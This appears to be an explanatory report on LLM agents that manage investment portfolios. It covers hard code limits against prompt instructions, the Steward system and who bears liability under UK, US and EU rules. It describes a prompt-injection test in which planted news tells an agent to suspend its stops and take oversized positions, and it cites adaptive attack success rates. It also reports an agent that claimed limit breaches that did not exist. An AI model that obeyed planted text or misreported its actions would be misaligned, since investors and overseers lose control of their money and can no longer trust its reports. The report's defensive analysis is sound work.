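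Because the evidence builds up slowly, an institution loses little by requiring a person to approve every change. The meta agent could still find errors and suggest corrections, and a person can confirm a clear programming mistake without decades of returns.

### Does more review make the portfolio safer?

*The Self-Driving Portfolio: Promise, Pitfalls, and the Practitioner Gap* (2026) criticises the April version of the design. It is a post on the blog of the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, and reflects its author's own views. Because it draws on studies of other systems with several agents, it describes problems that could occur in this design, not problems that have been observed in it.

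One of its warnings is that later agents treat an early mistake as fact. The design is exposed to this because the macro agent's view of the economy reaches all 18 asset-class agents, affects how much the votes count and makes up part of the CIO agent's scoring. If the macro agent was wrong to judge that the economy was late in its cycle in March, none of these later steps would provide an independent check.

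The post also warns of false consensus, since agents that share a model tend to endorse each other's work. All the agents in the March run used the same language model. The 96 points out of 100 could reflect correlated errors, or the agents could have agreed because maximum diversification really was the best proposal and they had all read the same reviews and risk reports. To find out which, the institution could repeat the vote with models from several companies. Ang and colleagues also suggest mixing models, or combining language models with ordinary optimisers.

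Wu and Lepetit (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI for Financial Applications*, a survey for the asset manager Amundi. They find that invented facts and results that nobody can reproduce often limit autonomy more than the arrangement of the agents does, and that more complex arrangements can make performance worse. They discuss AlphaAgents, a BlackRock system in which three agents debate whether to buy a stock. The debate can expose an invented fact only if the agents disagree about it. If they all believe it, someone has to check it against an outside source.

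This weakens the case for 42 reviews by agents that share a model. A program that compares each quoted inflation figure with the official statistic would probably catch more factual errors and cost much less. The reviews may still be useful for questions of judgement that can't be checked against an outside source, such as whether a method relies too heavily on past returns.

Ang and colleagues have a stronger case on record-keeping. Their agents write down reasons at every step, which many human committees don't do. The CFA Institute post objects that a decision may still be hard to explain, or to attribute to a responsible person, when dozens of agents vote and another keeps revising their instructions. Wu and Lepetit add that variation between runs complicates audits. An auditor would have the written reasons but might be unable to reproduce the decision.

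The committee also has a great deal to read. The agent for large American companies writes a report with 13 sections. If the agents for the other asset classes do the same, the committee receives 234 sections, plus 42 reviews and 21 proposals. The design was supposed to relieve the shortage of human attention, but checking its output properly takes a lot of attention. Ang and colleagues recognise the danger that a committee will approve the memo without examining it.

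The CFA Institute post's last objection is that such systems may be least reliable in a crisis. It cites a study by Voronina and colleagues in which portfolios built with language models did well in stable markets but worse in volatile ones. Wu and Lepetit cite the same study's finding that portfolios did better when the model chose the stocks and a conventional optimiser set the weights. The 44-agent system already leaves most of the calculation to conventional methods, which is one of its strengths.

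An institution with long-term targets also has time to check the system's recommendations. It can run the whole system 20 times before a quarterly meeting and see how much the weights vary, which matters more than any single result. It can ask staff to verify the few assumptions the recommendation depends on most. And it can compare the portfolio with a plain mix of shares, bonds and cash at the same level of risk, a test the March portfolio didn't clearly pass.

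Few regulated institutions could hand all their money to a language model at once. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) describes live trading by a fully autonomous system as typically infeasible without extensive testing in stages. In its backtest, a portfolio split equally between a Japanese share index and a group of language-model strategies had a higher Sharpe ratio than either half alone. This is weak evidence of the agents' skill, because any two investments that don't move closely together can produce such a result. But it does mean that an institution could get some of the benefit while keeping most of its money under its existing process.

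## Which controls hold when the model is wrong?

An institution that lets a language model manage even a small part of its money needs a way to stop a bad order. Developers mainly use an instruction in the model's prompt, a second model that reviews the first one's decisions, or a hard limit that ordinary code enforces outside any language model. These controls fail in very different ways, though they can sound equally strict in a product description.

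### One oversized order

Suppose the owner of the invented $100,000 portfolio allows at most 35% in bonds. Her agent already holds $27,000 of the bond fund, but it mistakes the cap for the amount to buy and proposes a $35,000 order, funded mostly by selling shares. The order would put 62% of the portfolio in bonds.

*LiveMACE* recorded a similar mistake. An agent trading cryptocurrencies had a written cap of 15% of the portfolio on each coin, but it ordered the full 15% of one coin and then ordered the same amount again in the same round. In another case, an agent reported "critical" breaches of the cap when there were none, and coherently explained how it was correcting them.

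If the owner relies on an instruction, nothing checks the $35,000 order. The 35% instruction is only text in the model's input, alongside news that may conflict with it or that an attacker may have planted. Models often follow such instructions, and all 90 proposals in Cai and colleagues' test kept to the two caps they were given. But even if those 90 proposals were independent, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or eight breaches a year for an agent that decides daily.

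A second model that is given both the order and the current holdings would probably calculate that 27 plus 35 is 62. It might miss this if it is given only the first model's claim that bonds will stay at 35%, or if both use the same underlying model and misread the cap in the same way. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues that a model used as a filter might block 99.9% of forbidden trades and still not guarantee compliance. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 forbidden orders got through would be 63%.

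A hard limit takes the holdings from the broker, adds the order and compares the total with the cap:

(27,000 + 35,000) / 100,000 = 62%, which is above 35%

The code can then reject the order or cut it to $8,000. Cutting it keeps the portfolio within the limit but still buys $8,000 of bonds because of a misreading. When a proposal is this far over the limit, rejecting it and alerting the owner is safer, since such a large error suggests something is wrong with the model's reasoning.

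A cap of $10,000 on each order would allow four orders of $8,750, which add up to the same $35,000, so the code has to count existing holdings and pending orders. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes agents for prediction markets whose code limits each trade, total exposure, and related bets about the same event. The code also rejects orders based on outdated information.

Somebody also has to turn the written policy into code. Xia and colleagues note that some prototypes use a language model for this, which means a layer that should be predictable again depends on a model. A person can reduce that risk by testing the code on examples such as the $35,000 order before any money is at stake.

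### Few designs describe a hard limit

Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic trading designs, selected from 127 papers, on how they handle market stress and attacks. No paper describes a halt that works without waiting for a language model. Three designs received partial credit for fast reaction. One of them, TradingAgents, has a risk team that can override risky trades, but the team consists of agents that debate before deciding.

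Seven of the designs have released code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in as part of its report. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy that the program never calls. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its released code has neither.

The seven releases are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, so a limit would have had nothing to block. The missing limits become dangerous only when someone connects a prototype to a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that a running product may have a halt that its paper doesn't mention. They used a language model to read the code, but they also ran an ordinary pattern search on the parts that would send orders or limit risk.

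The audit also shows that it matters where a limit is kept. ContestTrade and FinRobot run code written by the model on the operator's machine without isolating it, so that code might be able to change a position limit stored there. A limit is safer at the broker or on a separate system that the agent can't modify.

Products have somewhat better controls. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) scores 26 systems for trading options, including all eight broker interfaces the researchers found. Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce some limit outside the model before an order goes out. None of the 26 verifies the sources of its text or checks its market data against a second source. The researchers chose nine of the systems to cover a variety of designs, so these proportions don't describe the whole market.

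Options also show why a limit on size may not limit losses. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 a share and buys another at $95 for protection, receiving a net $1 a share. It can lose at most $400. Without the second put, and still receiving $1 a share, it can lose up to $9,900. A cap on the number of options sold would allow both trades. Only four of the 22 systems calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a limit on it before the trade.

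Some checks add little protection because the agent can pass them on its own. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the agent that requests the trial also receives and uses the code that confirms it.

### Steward keeps judgement away from arithmetic

Steward, the nine-agent system that Feng and colleagues ran in paper trading, has one of the most detailed published sets of hard limits. The language models propose holdings, and ordinary code restricts which of them the system may buy.

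Each agent except the news agent must fill in a form with fixed fields for its reasoning and conclusion, and an incomplete form fails validation. The agent that studies prices, for example, can't recommend a purchase without giving a stop price. The news agent's report also has fixed fields. Only the agents for news and company filings read the original text. Code then discards any reported change in the news whose keywords and company symbols appear in neither the articles nor the earlier record. The portfolio manager agent receives the resulting reports but not the headlines.

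The manager names a stock, a target weight, its level of conviction and a condition that would prove the idea wrong. The form accepts no weight above 20%, so a request for 45% is invalid before any risk check begins. Code then works out the order. With account value E, target weight w, share price P and stop price S, the number of shares is

the smaller of w × E / P and 0.005 × E / (P − S)

If the manager wants 20% of a $100,000 account in a $100 share with a stop at $95, the first expression gives 200 shares and the second gives 100. The code buys 100, so a sale at the stop price would lose $500, or 0.5% of the account.

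A second set of rules blocks any purchase that would

- put more than 20% of the account in one stock or more than 40% in one sector,
- raise total investment above 90% or make cash negative,
- lack a stop price, or
- follow a loss of 3% on the day.

Only plans that pass these rules reach the risk manager, which is a language model. It can reject a plan or make it smaller, but it can't approve anything the code has blocked. This order suits a fallible reviewer because its mistakes can't weaken the limits. In a simulation based on the recorded decisions, the risk manager's changes lowered volatility from 15.0% to 11.9% with slightly higher returns.

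Steward has a circuit breaker that checks the account's losses every half hour. If the account has lost 3% that day, the breaker cancels open purchases and sells everything.

Feng and colleagues designed Steward so that a failure can only prevent actions. If the risk manager's call fails, the system rejects the plan, and if the portfolio manager fails, it sends no orders. This is sensible for purchases but less obviously safe for sales, because the owner remains exposed if an agent fails to cut a position when it should. When the agent that reviews holdings fails, Steward relies on the stop orders it has already placed at the broker.

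### What the system may rewrite

Every quarter, another language model reviews Steward's results and can propose up to three additions to the agents' prompts. The proposal form lists six agents but omits the risk manager and the agent that reviews holdings, so the model cannot propose additions to their prompts. The position limits and order arithmetic are in code that proposals cannot change. These restrictions are much stricter than those in the 44-agent design for institutions, in which the meta agent may edit other agents' Python code.

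Code also screens the wording of each proposal. It rejects proposals that contain words such as "always" or "override", are too long, or nearly copy existing instructions. It saves each quarter's changes together so that the operators can undo them in one step.

Only two quarterly reviews have taken place. In the first, the code rejected the only proposal because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. Feng and colleagues tested the proposal anyway by rerunning recorded mornings, and it changed almost nothing. The second proposal passed. It instructed the agent that reviews each day to say clearly whether to act on opportunities it had repeatedly missed. The agent did so in 5 of 20 reruns, compared with none before the change. These results show that the code can keep changes within set limits, but not that it can select good ones.

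The operators can still change the limits. Between the two reviews, they raised the maximum length of a proposal to 300 characters. Preventing the model from editing the limits therefore doesn't protect the account from a careless edit by a person.

### How much the tests of Steward prove

Steward gained 5.0% in its 102 days of paper trading, while SPY gained 12.4%. Steward's largest drawdown was 6.0%, compared with 4.5% for SPY and 2.5% for a mix of SPY and Treasury bills with the same average exposure to shares.

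Feng and colleagues emphasise the weeks from 22 June to 29 July, when a fund of semiconductor companies fell 24.6% and Steward lost 0.3%. But the agents had sold their semiconductor stocks in May, so there was little loss for the hard limits to contain. SPY fell 2.0% over the same weeks, which alone would imply a loss of about 0.3% at Steward's beta of 0.16. The trial shows that the software can trade for five months without human decisions, but not how the circuit breaker works in a crash, because the breaker never had to sell anything.

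The researchers also reran 20 recorded mornings to compare Steward's team of agents with a single model that received the same raw data. The single model proposed putting 41% of the account into new purchases each morning, compared with 19% for the team. Over the next five days, the single model's choices trailed the market by 1.35 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.44, while the returns on the team's choices were indistinguishable from the market's. This is reasonable evidence that the team trades less, but 20 mornings are too few to rank the designs by return. The comparison also leaves out the hard limits, which apply at a later step.

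For the injection test, Feng and colleagues added hostile text to ten recorded mornings. One text was an order to put 45% in a single stock, another was a promise of a 300% gain, and the third was an order to suspend the system's stops and put 60% in a fund that rises when the market falls. The news agent left out the first two in all 20 attempts. When the researchers gave all three texts directly to the portfolio manager, it followed none of them in 30 attempts.

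Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%, and the attempts used only three texts. A real attacker would keep adjusting the text, and Wang and Saxena cite tests on general-purpose agents in which such adaptive attacks succeeded 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro. If an attack on Steward succeeded, the form would reject a 45% position but accept a 19% one.

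The backtest comes closest to testing the hard limits themselves. It covers 2015 to 2026. Because it uses no language model, a model's memory of past prices can't distort the results. Each week a simple program bought ten of 80 stocks, chosen either at random or because they had risen the most.

| Stocks bought | Rules | Yearly return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (median of 50 runs) | None | 17% | 37% | 0.81 |
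| Random (median of 50 runs) | All | 14% | 28% | 0.82 |
| Rising | None | 61% | 61% | 1.15 |
| Rising | All | 41% | 33% | 1.30 |
| Rising | All except stops | 40% | 36% | 1.26 |
| Rising | All except circuit breaker | 50% | 60% | 1.09 |

The rules reduced the largest drawdown in all 50 random runs. The Sharpe ratio hardly changed for random stocks, so the rules mostly reduced risk and return together, as holding more cash would. Keeping at least 10% in cash would alone reduce a 37% drawdown to about 33%.

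The returns are unrealistically high because the 80 stocks come from a 2026 list, which favours companies that had done well by then. Only the differences between the rules are informative, and even those may not carry over to live trading. The simulated breaker sells at the close after a 3% loss and buys back at the next open, so much of its benefit may come from avoiding a few bad nights. The live breaker can sell at any half-hourly check, possibly in the middle of a fall. The backtest also charges only 5 basis points per trade and assumes the sales don't move prices.

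### Should a loss limit sell or stop?

Steward's design conflicts with Wang and Saxena's simulated market on that last assumption. Selling everything after a 3% loss may protect one account, but when many agents in the simulation sold at a 3% loss, their selling turned most shocks into collapses.

In the simulation, an agent holds one stock and sells when that position has lost 3%, whereas Steward's breaker applies to the whole account. A stock at the 20% cap would have to fall 15% in a day to reduce the account's value by 3%. With 56% of the money invested, as in the trial, the holdings together would have to fall about 5.4%. A scare about one company would therefore rarely trigger the breaker, but a severe fall in the whole market could trigger it in many similar accounts within the same half-hour. Steward's stop orders on individual stocks are closer to the simulated rule.

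There is a good argument for selling when the agent is at fault, because freezing the account keeps any wrong investments it has bought. But a 3% loss doesn't show whether the agent or the market caused it. Forced selling is also less necessary for Steward than for many investors, because its rules forbid borrowing and so no lender can demand repayment.

For a diversified investor without debt, the better default at the threshold is probably to block new purchases, cancel pending ones and alert a person, who can then decide what to sell. *Beyond Forecasting* similarly only freezes new positions after a large drawdown in the whole portfolio, though it still sells individual positions that lose too much. An investor who has borrowed may have to sell automatically, but can do so in stages and hold enough cash that forced sales are rare.

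### A safeguard that was switched off

Hard limits work only while they are running. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers four agents that traded mainly cryptocurrencies from February to August 2026. Its authors work for Hygentra, which runs the agents. Of the 2,627 completed positions, 82% were simulated.

The company's software enforced the stop that the agent declared for each position, and 97.5% of the total loss stayed within those stops. In 23 of 24 trading runs, the agents kept to their limit of five open positions. These controls limit losses but don't make an agent better at choosing trades, and one of the four agents lost money overall despite following its rules.

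From 13 to 25 August, while the company moved its systems, the people running the software disabled its stops through a configuration setting. No model had disobeyed a rule. These agents often bet on falling prices, and Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two days during that period, its largest daily gains of the study.

A simple defence is to have the code check that its stops are active before each purchase, and block the purchase if they aren't. Stop orders held at the broker add further protection because they keep working when the agent's own computer fails.

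### Can a person catch the mistake?

Many institutions will want a person to approve each trade. The delay matters little for an ordinary allocation decision. Waiting an hour for approval typically changes the proceeds of the $6,000 share sale by about $35 in either direction. But in a crash that takes ten minutes, the approval may arrive after prices have stopped falling.

Whether a person can review a model's decisions also depends on how many it makes. Steward placed 492 orders in 102 days, about five a day, which a person could review in half an hour. GPT-5.5's hourly portfolio in the TradeArena test needed 2,924 corrections in 40 trading hours, or one every 49 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to review thoughtfully.

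Each decision also contains many numbers to check. In a sample of Steward's records, the portfolio manager cited an average of 59 numbers per decision, and the agent that studies prices cited more than 1,500 per report. Feng and colleagues used a program to trace the numbers. It matched 99.9% of them to the agents' inputs, instructions or calculations, and found three that the models may have invented. The program couldn't check whether the inputs were true, but no human reviewer could trace that many numbers every morning. Some figures are also hard to judge by eye. An approver can compare a price with a chart, but has to redo the calculation to check a volatility forecast.

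A human reviewer's attention is harder to measure. Steward's risk manager rejected 4 of 90 plans, so a person with the same record would approve about 20 between rejections. Ang and colleagues base their warning about inattentive committees on work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who described how operators lose track of a situation while monitoring an automated system. Investors could plausibly respond like operators in aviation and industry, but that work didn't test investors. None of the trading studies here measured how often a human reviewer catches a bad order, so it would be unwise to assume a particular success rate.

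Ang and colleagues suggest that the committee record its response to each departure from policy that the system flags. This makes it harder to approve a memo without reading it, though a committee can still fill in the record out of habit. An institution could also occasionally insert a proposal with a known error, such as the $35,000 bond order, and count how many reviewers notice the error.

Human approval is more useful when fewer decisions require it. Code can check every order against the limits, while a person approves changes to the limits and the few unusually large orders. If nobody responds to a request for approval, a purchase should expire, but a sale the owner agreed to in advance, for example to repay a loan, should go ahead.

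A person also needs to be able to stop the agent at any time. Wang and Saxena recommend a human stop that always overrides the agent. They cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks had no such stop for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures. The stop should work at the broker, by withdrawing the agent's permission to trade and cancelling its open orders, because a malfunctioning agent may not respond to a stop command.

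## Who answers for the agent's decisions?

Stopping the agent, even successfully, does not undo the trades it has already made. Someone has to bear any losses and explain the trades to the people whose money was invested.

### An overnight breach

Suppose a British pension fund has given £100 million to an asset manager in London. Their written agreement, the mandate, allows at most 50% of the money to be in shares. The manager uses an LLM agent that runs on a vendor's software and calls a model from an AI company. The 50% cap is in the agent's prompt, but no code enforces it.

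On Tuesday evening the AI company replaces the model with a new version. It had told the vendor two weeks earlier, but the vendor didn't tell the manager. Shares make up 46% of the portfolio, but the new version leaves out a fund of European shares and calculates 36%. Overnight the agent buys £8 million of shares in Tokyo, in 80 purchases of £100,000, one every three minutes of trading. The portfolio's allocation to shares passes the cap after two hours and ends at 54%. The manager's staff notice at 7:00, when Tokyo has closed, and by the time they can sell, the shares have fallen 3%.

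The loss is £120,000 on the £4 million above the cap, or £240,000 on the whole purchase. Either figure is defensible, because the first £4 million was within the mandate but resulted from the same miscount. The mandate should specify in advance which figure applies. It should also give any gain from a breach to the fund, since a manager that could keep the gains would have a reason to tolerate breaches.

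*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites the Law Commission's position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The agent therefore can't be held liable for its decisions, which leaves the trustees and four companies as the parties who might be.

The trustees chose the manager and agreed the cap, and they answer to the fund's members. They would share the blame if they never asked how the manager enforced the cap, or if the mandate did not make clear whether the cap applied at all times or only at the end of each month.

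The manager promised to keep to the mandate and decided to use the agent, so the fund would normally claim against the manager first. The fund doesn't have to prove which company's software failed.

The manager can then try to recover the money from the vendor, which failed to pass on the notice. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of £50,000, the manager still bears at least £70,000 of a £120,000 loss. A claim against the AI company would be harder, because it announced the change and probably never promised that its model would count shares correctly. The broker received valid orders from a client with enough cash, and brokers usually don't know what a client's mandate says.

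The manager therefore bears most of the loss, although the AI company controls the model. Mills makes the general point that firms stay accountable even when a model's behaviour and changes to it are partly outside their control. This gives a manager a strong reason to refuse any arrangement that lets somebody else change the model without the manager's consent.

### Britain holds a named person responsible

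The FCA regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets. In late November 2026, it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it, so the manager in the example can't pass that responsibility to its vendor.

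A firm also has to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks this creates, and which controls are needed in real time and under stress. A manager whose only control was a prompt instruction would find it difficult to show this. Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* describes the same central expectation for asset managers, however sophisticated their systems.

The page gives guidance on rules that already bind firms. The most relevant is the Senior Managers Regime, under which a named individual must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area of the business. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so it would give more protection to the owner of the invented $100,000 portfolio than to a pension fund.

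The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also gives examples of how firms behave, drawn from its supervision and from its AI Lab, where firms test systems. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator called for clear limits on agents when it outlined good and poor practice. These examples aren't binding, but a senior manager who ignored them could find it harder to argue after a breach that the steps taken were reasonable.

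Technology companies can't avoid regulation by calling themselves technology providers. Albu reports that the FCA looks at what an agent does, and that financial advice, credit broking and payment services are among the activities that may need authorisation. The AI company in the example probably doesn't need authorisation because it only supplies a general model, but a company that offered British consumers an agent to choose their investments might need it.

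Firms must prepare for customers' agents as well as their own. The FCA asks them to work out how they would know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong.

### What the Mills Review would add

*The Mills Review* appeared in July 2026. Its proposals are recommendations, and the FCA's board and executives decide whether to adopt them.

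Mills describes five roles for a person working with an AI system. An operator uses the system as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, a consultant receives its recommendations and decides, an approver authorises actions it has prepared, and an observer monitors it as it acts within agreed limits. Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles but is harder to apply to an approver. For an observer, accountability remains formally clear, but a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. The overnight agent is at the observer end of this scale, but nobody was monitoring it at two in the morning.

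Mills proposes minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers. Each agent would have an identity linked to its customer and a mandate that other firms could verify. The mandate would state what the agent may do, within what limits, and how the customer can withdraw permission. Mills also wants standards for showing what an agent did and whether its controls worked, including tests during live operation.

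The preferred route is to write these standards as part of Open Finance, the FCA's work on sharing customers' financial data between firms. Mills concedes that this may be too slow. Agents could be managing savings and investments before the standards exist, as they already are at some American brokers.

Mills recommends that the FCA clarify what "reasonable steps" means for accountability within firms when systems act with more autonomy. Firms would be expected to keep testing systems after deployment and to have controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected range. This would help the manager's senior staff as much before a breach as after one, because they would know what they had to do.

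Mills also wants the FCA to use its own AI tools to compare results across firms, because a change in a widely used model may look too small to act on within any single firm. Suppose an update causes a breach on 1% of nights at each of 200 managers. Each manager would see two or three breaches a year and might treat them as isolated mistakes. A regulator with data from all 200 would see about two on the first night. The comparison works only if firms report promptly and in a common format, which Mills acknowledges may be a challenge for existing reporting.

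Mills also recommends reviewing, within three to six months, how general-purpose models affect people's finances outside the FCA's remit. That review should therefore finish by January 2027.

### American rules and an unanswered letter

In the United States, brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's annual oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, was the first in the series to discuss the risks of AI agents (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that decisions with many steps can be hard to trace.

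The report advises firms to consider extra controls. A summary by the consultancy iason lists restrictions on access, tracking of the agent's actions, and defined guardrails. The binding requirements come from older rules. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* explains that the existing rules on supervision (Rule 3110), communications and record-keeping apply to generative AI. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, includes agents that execute trades among the types that firms are exploring, and states that the post creates no new requirements.

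This guidance mainly covers tools that brokers use themselves. It gives much less help when a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, as Robinhood allows. In a letter of 23 June 2026 to SEC chairman Paul Atkins, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats pointed out that platforms offering this service disclaim any control over or supervision of the agents.

In their letter, Foster and Sherman put 13 questions to the SEC. They ask whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses someone else's agent, what liability AI developers bear, and when a developer would have to register as an investment adviser. They also ask whether the SEC has required transaction logs, a process for disputes, or limits on funding and order size. They urge the SEC to return to the proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology that it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025.

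The signatories asked for answers by 31 July, but they belonged to the minority party and couldn't compel any. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. One blogger's search can't rule out a private or later answer, but a private answer wouldn't inform brokers or customers.

Atkins (2026) had already indicated a general preference in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, where he recalled how the SEC treated electronic trading systems in the late 1990s. The agency gave them room to develop and issued narrow guidance, then wrote dedicated rules once the market had matured. According to *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he also rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime and said that firms should expect scrutiny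 of how they govern and explain their models. He did not answer the question about customers' agents in either statement.

The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to an agent's orders no matter who runs the agent. It requires a broker with access to an exchange to check orders before they go out. The checks must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed a client's credit limit, look wrong in price or size, or duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to control these checks itself, so it can't leave them to the agent's developer.

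The rule protects the broker and the market more than the client. If the agent had bought American shares and the broker's limits had been £1 million an order and £20 million in total, all 80 purchases would have passed. The broker would have stopped a single order for £80 million, and might have stopped an agent that sent the same order repeatedly after getting no confirmation. But the 50% cap is an agreement between the fund and its manager, so a broker will enforce it only if the manager supplies it and the broker agrees to check it.

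### European rules on algorithms

The European Union imposes the most specific duties for this case, although they predate LLM agents. Its Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) covers programs that decide, with little or no human intervention, whether, when or how much to trade. A language model that sets order sizes fits this description as well as a formula does. A system may fall outside it if a person must approve every order, unless another algorithm then executes the order.

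Detailed rules under the directive require a firm to test an algorithm before first use and before any substantial update. A person chosen by senior management must review material changes in advance. The firm also has to monitor its trading in real time and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.

If these duties had applied on Tuesday, the manager would have broken them as soon as the new model went live, before the agent bought anything. The manager couldn't review a change it didn't know about. In practice, a firm in this position has to keep the model version fixed, or at least get a contractual right to refuse an update.

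The kill function requirement would have helped less. The agent sent one order every three minutes, so there was rarely more than one to cancel. Cancelling open orders without revoking the agent's permission to trade would have prevented only one £100,000 purchase, and the agent would have sent its next order three minutes later.

These duties concern trading on European venues, so they might not cover purchases in Tokyo. They also may not apply to some fund managers who send orders through a broker.

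The EU's AI Act adds little on who answers for an agent's decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not managing a portfolio. The Act also imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, but these don't determine who pays for a mandate breach. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that firms are uncertain how the Act will treat agents in finance.

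The table shows the status of each text and what it would mean for the overnight breach, assuming the breach fell within its territory.

| Text | Status | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | Binding | A named person must show reasonable steps |
| FCA page on agents | Guidance | Buying the system doesn't shift responsibility |
| Mills Review | Recommendations | None until the FCA acts |
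| FINRA's Rule 3110 (US) | Binding on brokers | A broker must supervise agents it runs itself |
| FINRA's oversight report | Observations and advice | A broker should consider tracking and restricting agents |
| Market-access rule (US) | Binding on brokers | Oversized or duplicate orders should fail |
| House Democrats' letter | Request for information | None |
| MiFID II (EU) | Binding on firms in scope | Review and testing come before the update |
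| AI Act (EU) | Binding | Portfolio management isn't on the high-risk list |

### Warnings about AI that aren't about agents

Officials issued several warnings about AI and financial stability in 2026, but not all of them are evidence against trading agents. The most prominent came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who wrote on 28 August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reports that Bailey's main concerns were the high valuations and concentrated ownership of AI companies, rising borrowing by investors, and advanced models that could make cyberattacks faster and cheaper.

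A pension fund that has never used an agent would still suffer if AI shares fell or its bank were successfully attacked. These risks are serious, but they provide no evidence about whether an agent will keep to its mandate or whether many agents will sell together.

Other warnings do concern agents. Foster and Sherman ask whether models trained on similar data could herd and make markets more volatile. Mills expects that firms with similar models could make synchronised decisions, and that a change in one widely used model could quickly affect many firms. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a speech that discusses agentic trading and the possibility of a market-wide trading halt if faulty models cause a crash. The speech argues that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

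All of these describe possible events, and none reports a market fall that LLM agents caused. The best support for them therefore still comes from experiments, such as Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes.

Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reports that the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee wasn't confident that the financial system could cope with a major AI incident. Such an incident could be a failure at a shared supplier as well as a wave of selling.

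International bodies have started to respond. The Financial Stability Board consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI, and the international association of securities regulators published a toolkit for supervisors. According to Mills, these bodies aren't yet trying to set comprehensive standards.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI. It argues that existing frameworks deal with many of the risks and that flexible principles suit a fast-moving technology. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard finds that British regulators agree on this. The banking trade association UK Finance (2025) wants any intervention to target specific points of uncertainty and involve industry, and warns against acting too early.

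Banks and managers have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, and none of the firms that responded to Mills wanted to change senior managers' accountability. But the argument is sound for the overnight breach, because the manager would owe the fund the same money if a spreadsheet or a junior trader had miscounted the shares. Rules written for a particular kind of model would also become outdated quickly. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models in well under a year.

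The case for new rules is stronger where no regulated firm made the decision. In March 2026 the FCA and three other British regulators published a joint paper on agents. Financial Institutions News reports that the regulators agree agents don't fall outside existing regimes, while Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* concludes that agents expose gaps between those regimes. Both can be right, because several laws may apply to an agent at once while its user still has nobody to claim against.

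A private investor who connects her own agent to a broker has no asset manager to answer for its decisions, the broker disclaims supervision, and the developer may be unregulated. In Mills's consumer survey, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and few knew that they might have no formal route to compensation.

The Mills review concludes that the existing framework is fit for purpose, but other parts of the review suggest less confidence. The FCA's powers over critical suppliers are currently limited to systemic problems, and the review recommends asking the government to extend them. It also says that, at the highest level of autonomy, there may be a mismatch between the activities the law regulates and the companies that influence people's decisions.

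New liability rules would probably change little for pension funds and endowments, which would gain more from an agreed standard for reasonable steps and adequate records. Current liability rules do leave a gap for private investors, but a narrow rule could close much of it. It could require brokers that accept outside agents to offer limits on orders and losses, keep logs that customers can obtain, and run a dispute process. The letter to the SEC already lists most of these measures.

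### What to ask a manager

An institution can write its own requirements into the mandate without waiting for regulators. In *Agents on the Org Chart* (Institutional Investor, November 2026), Angelo Calvello imagines a hedge fund that shows a pension fund an organisational chart with three agents. "Atlas" drafts trade ideas, "Sentinel" monitors risk and "Ledger" reconciles positions. Each reports to a human, but the pension fund's staff don't know how to assess the agents.

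Such conversations are likely to become common. Calvello cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 55% of 131 managers had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy. While 69% reported greater efficiency, only 8% cited higher returns or lower volatility. A manager who presents agents as a source of returns should therefore bring evidence.

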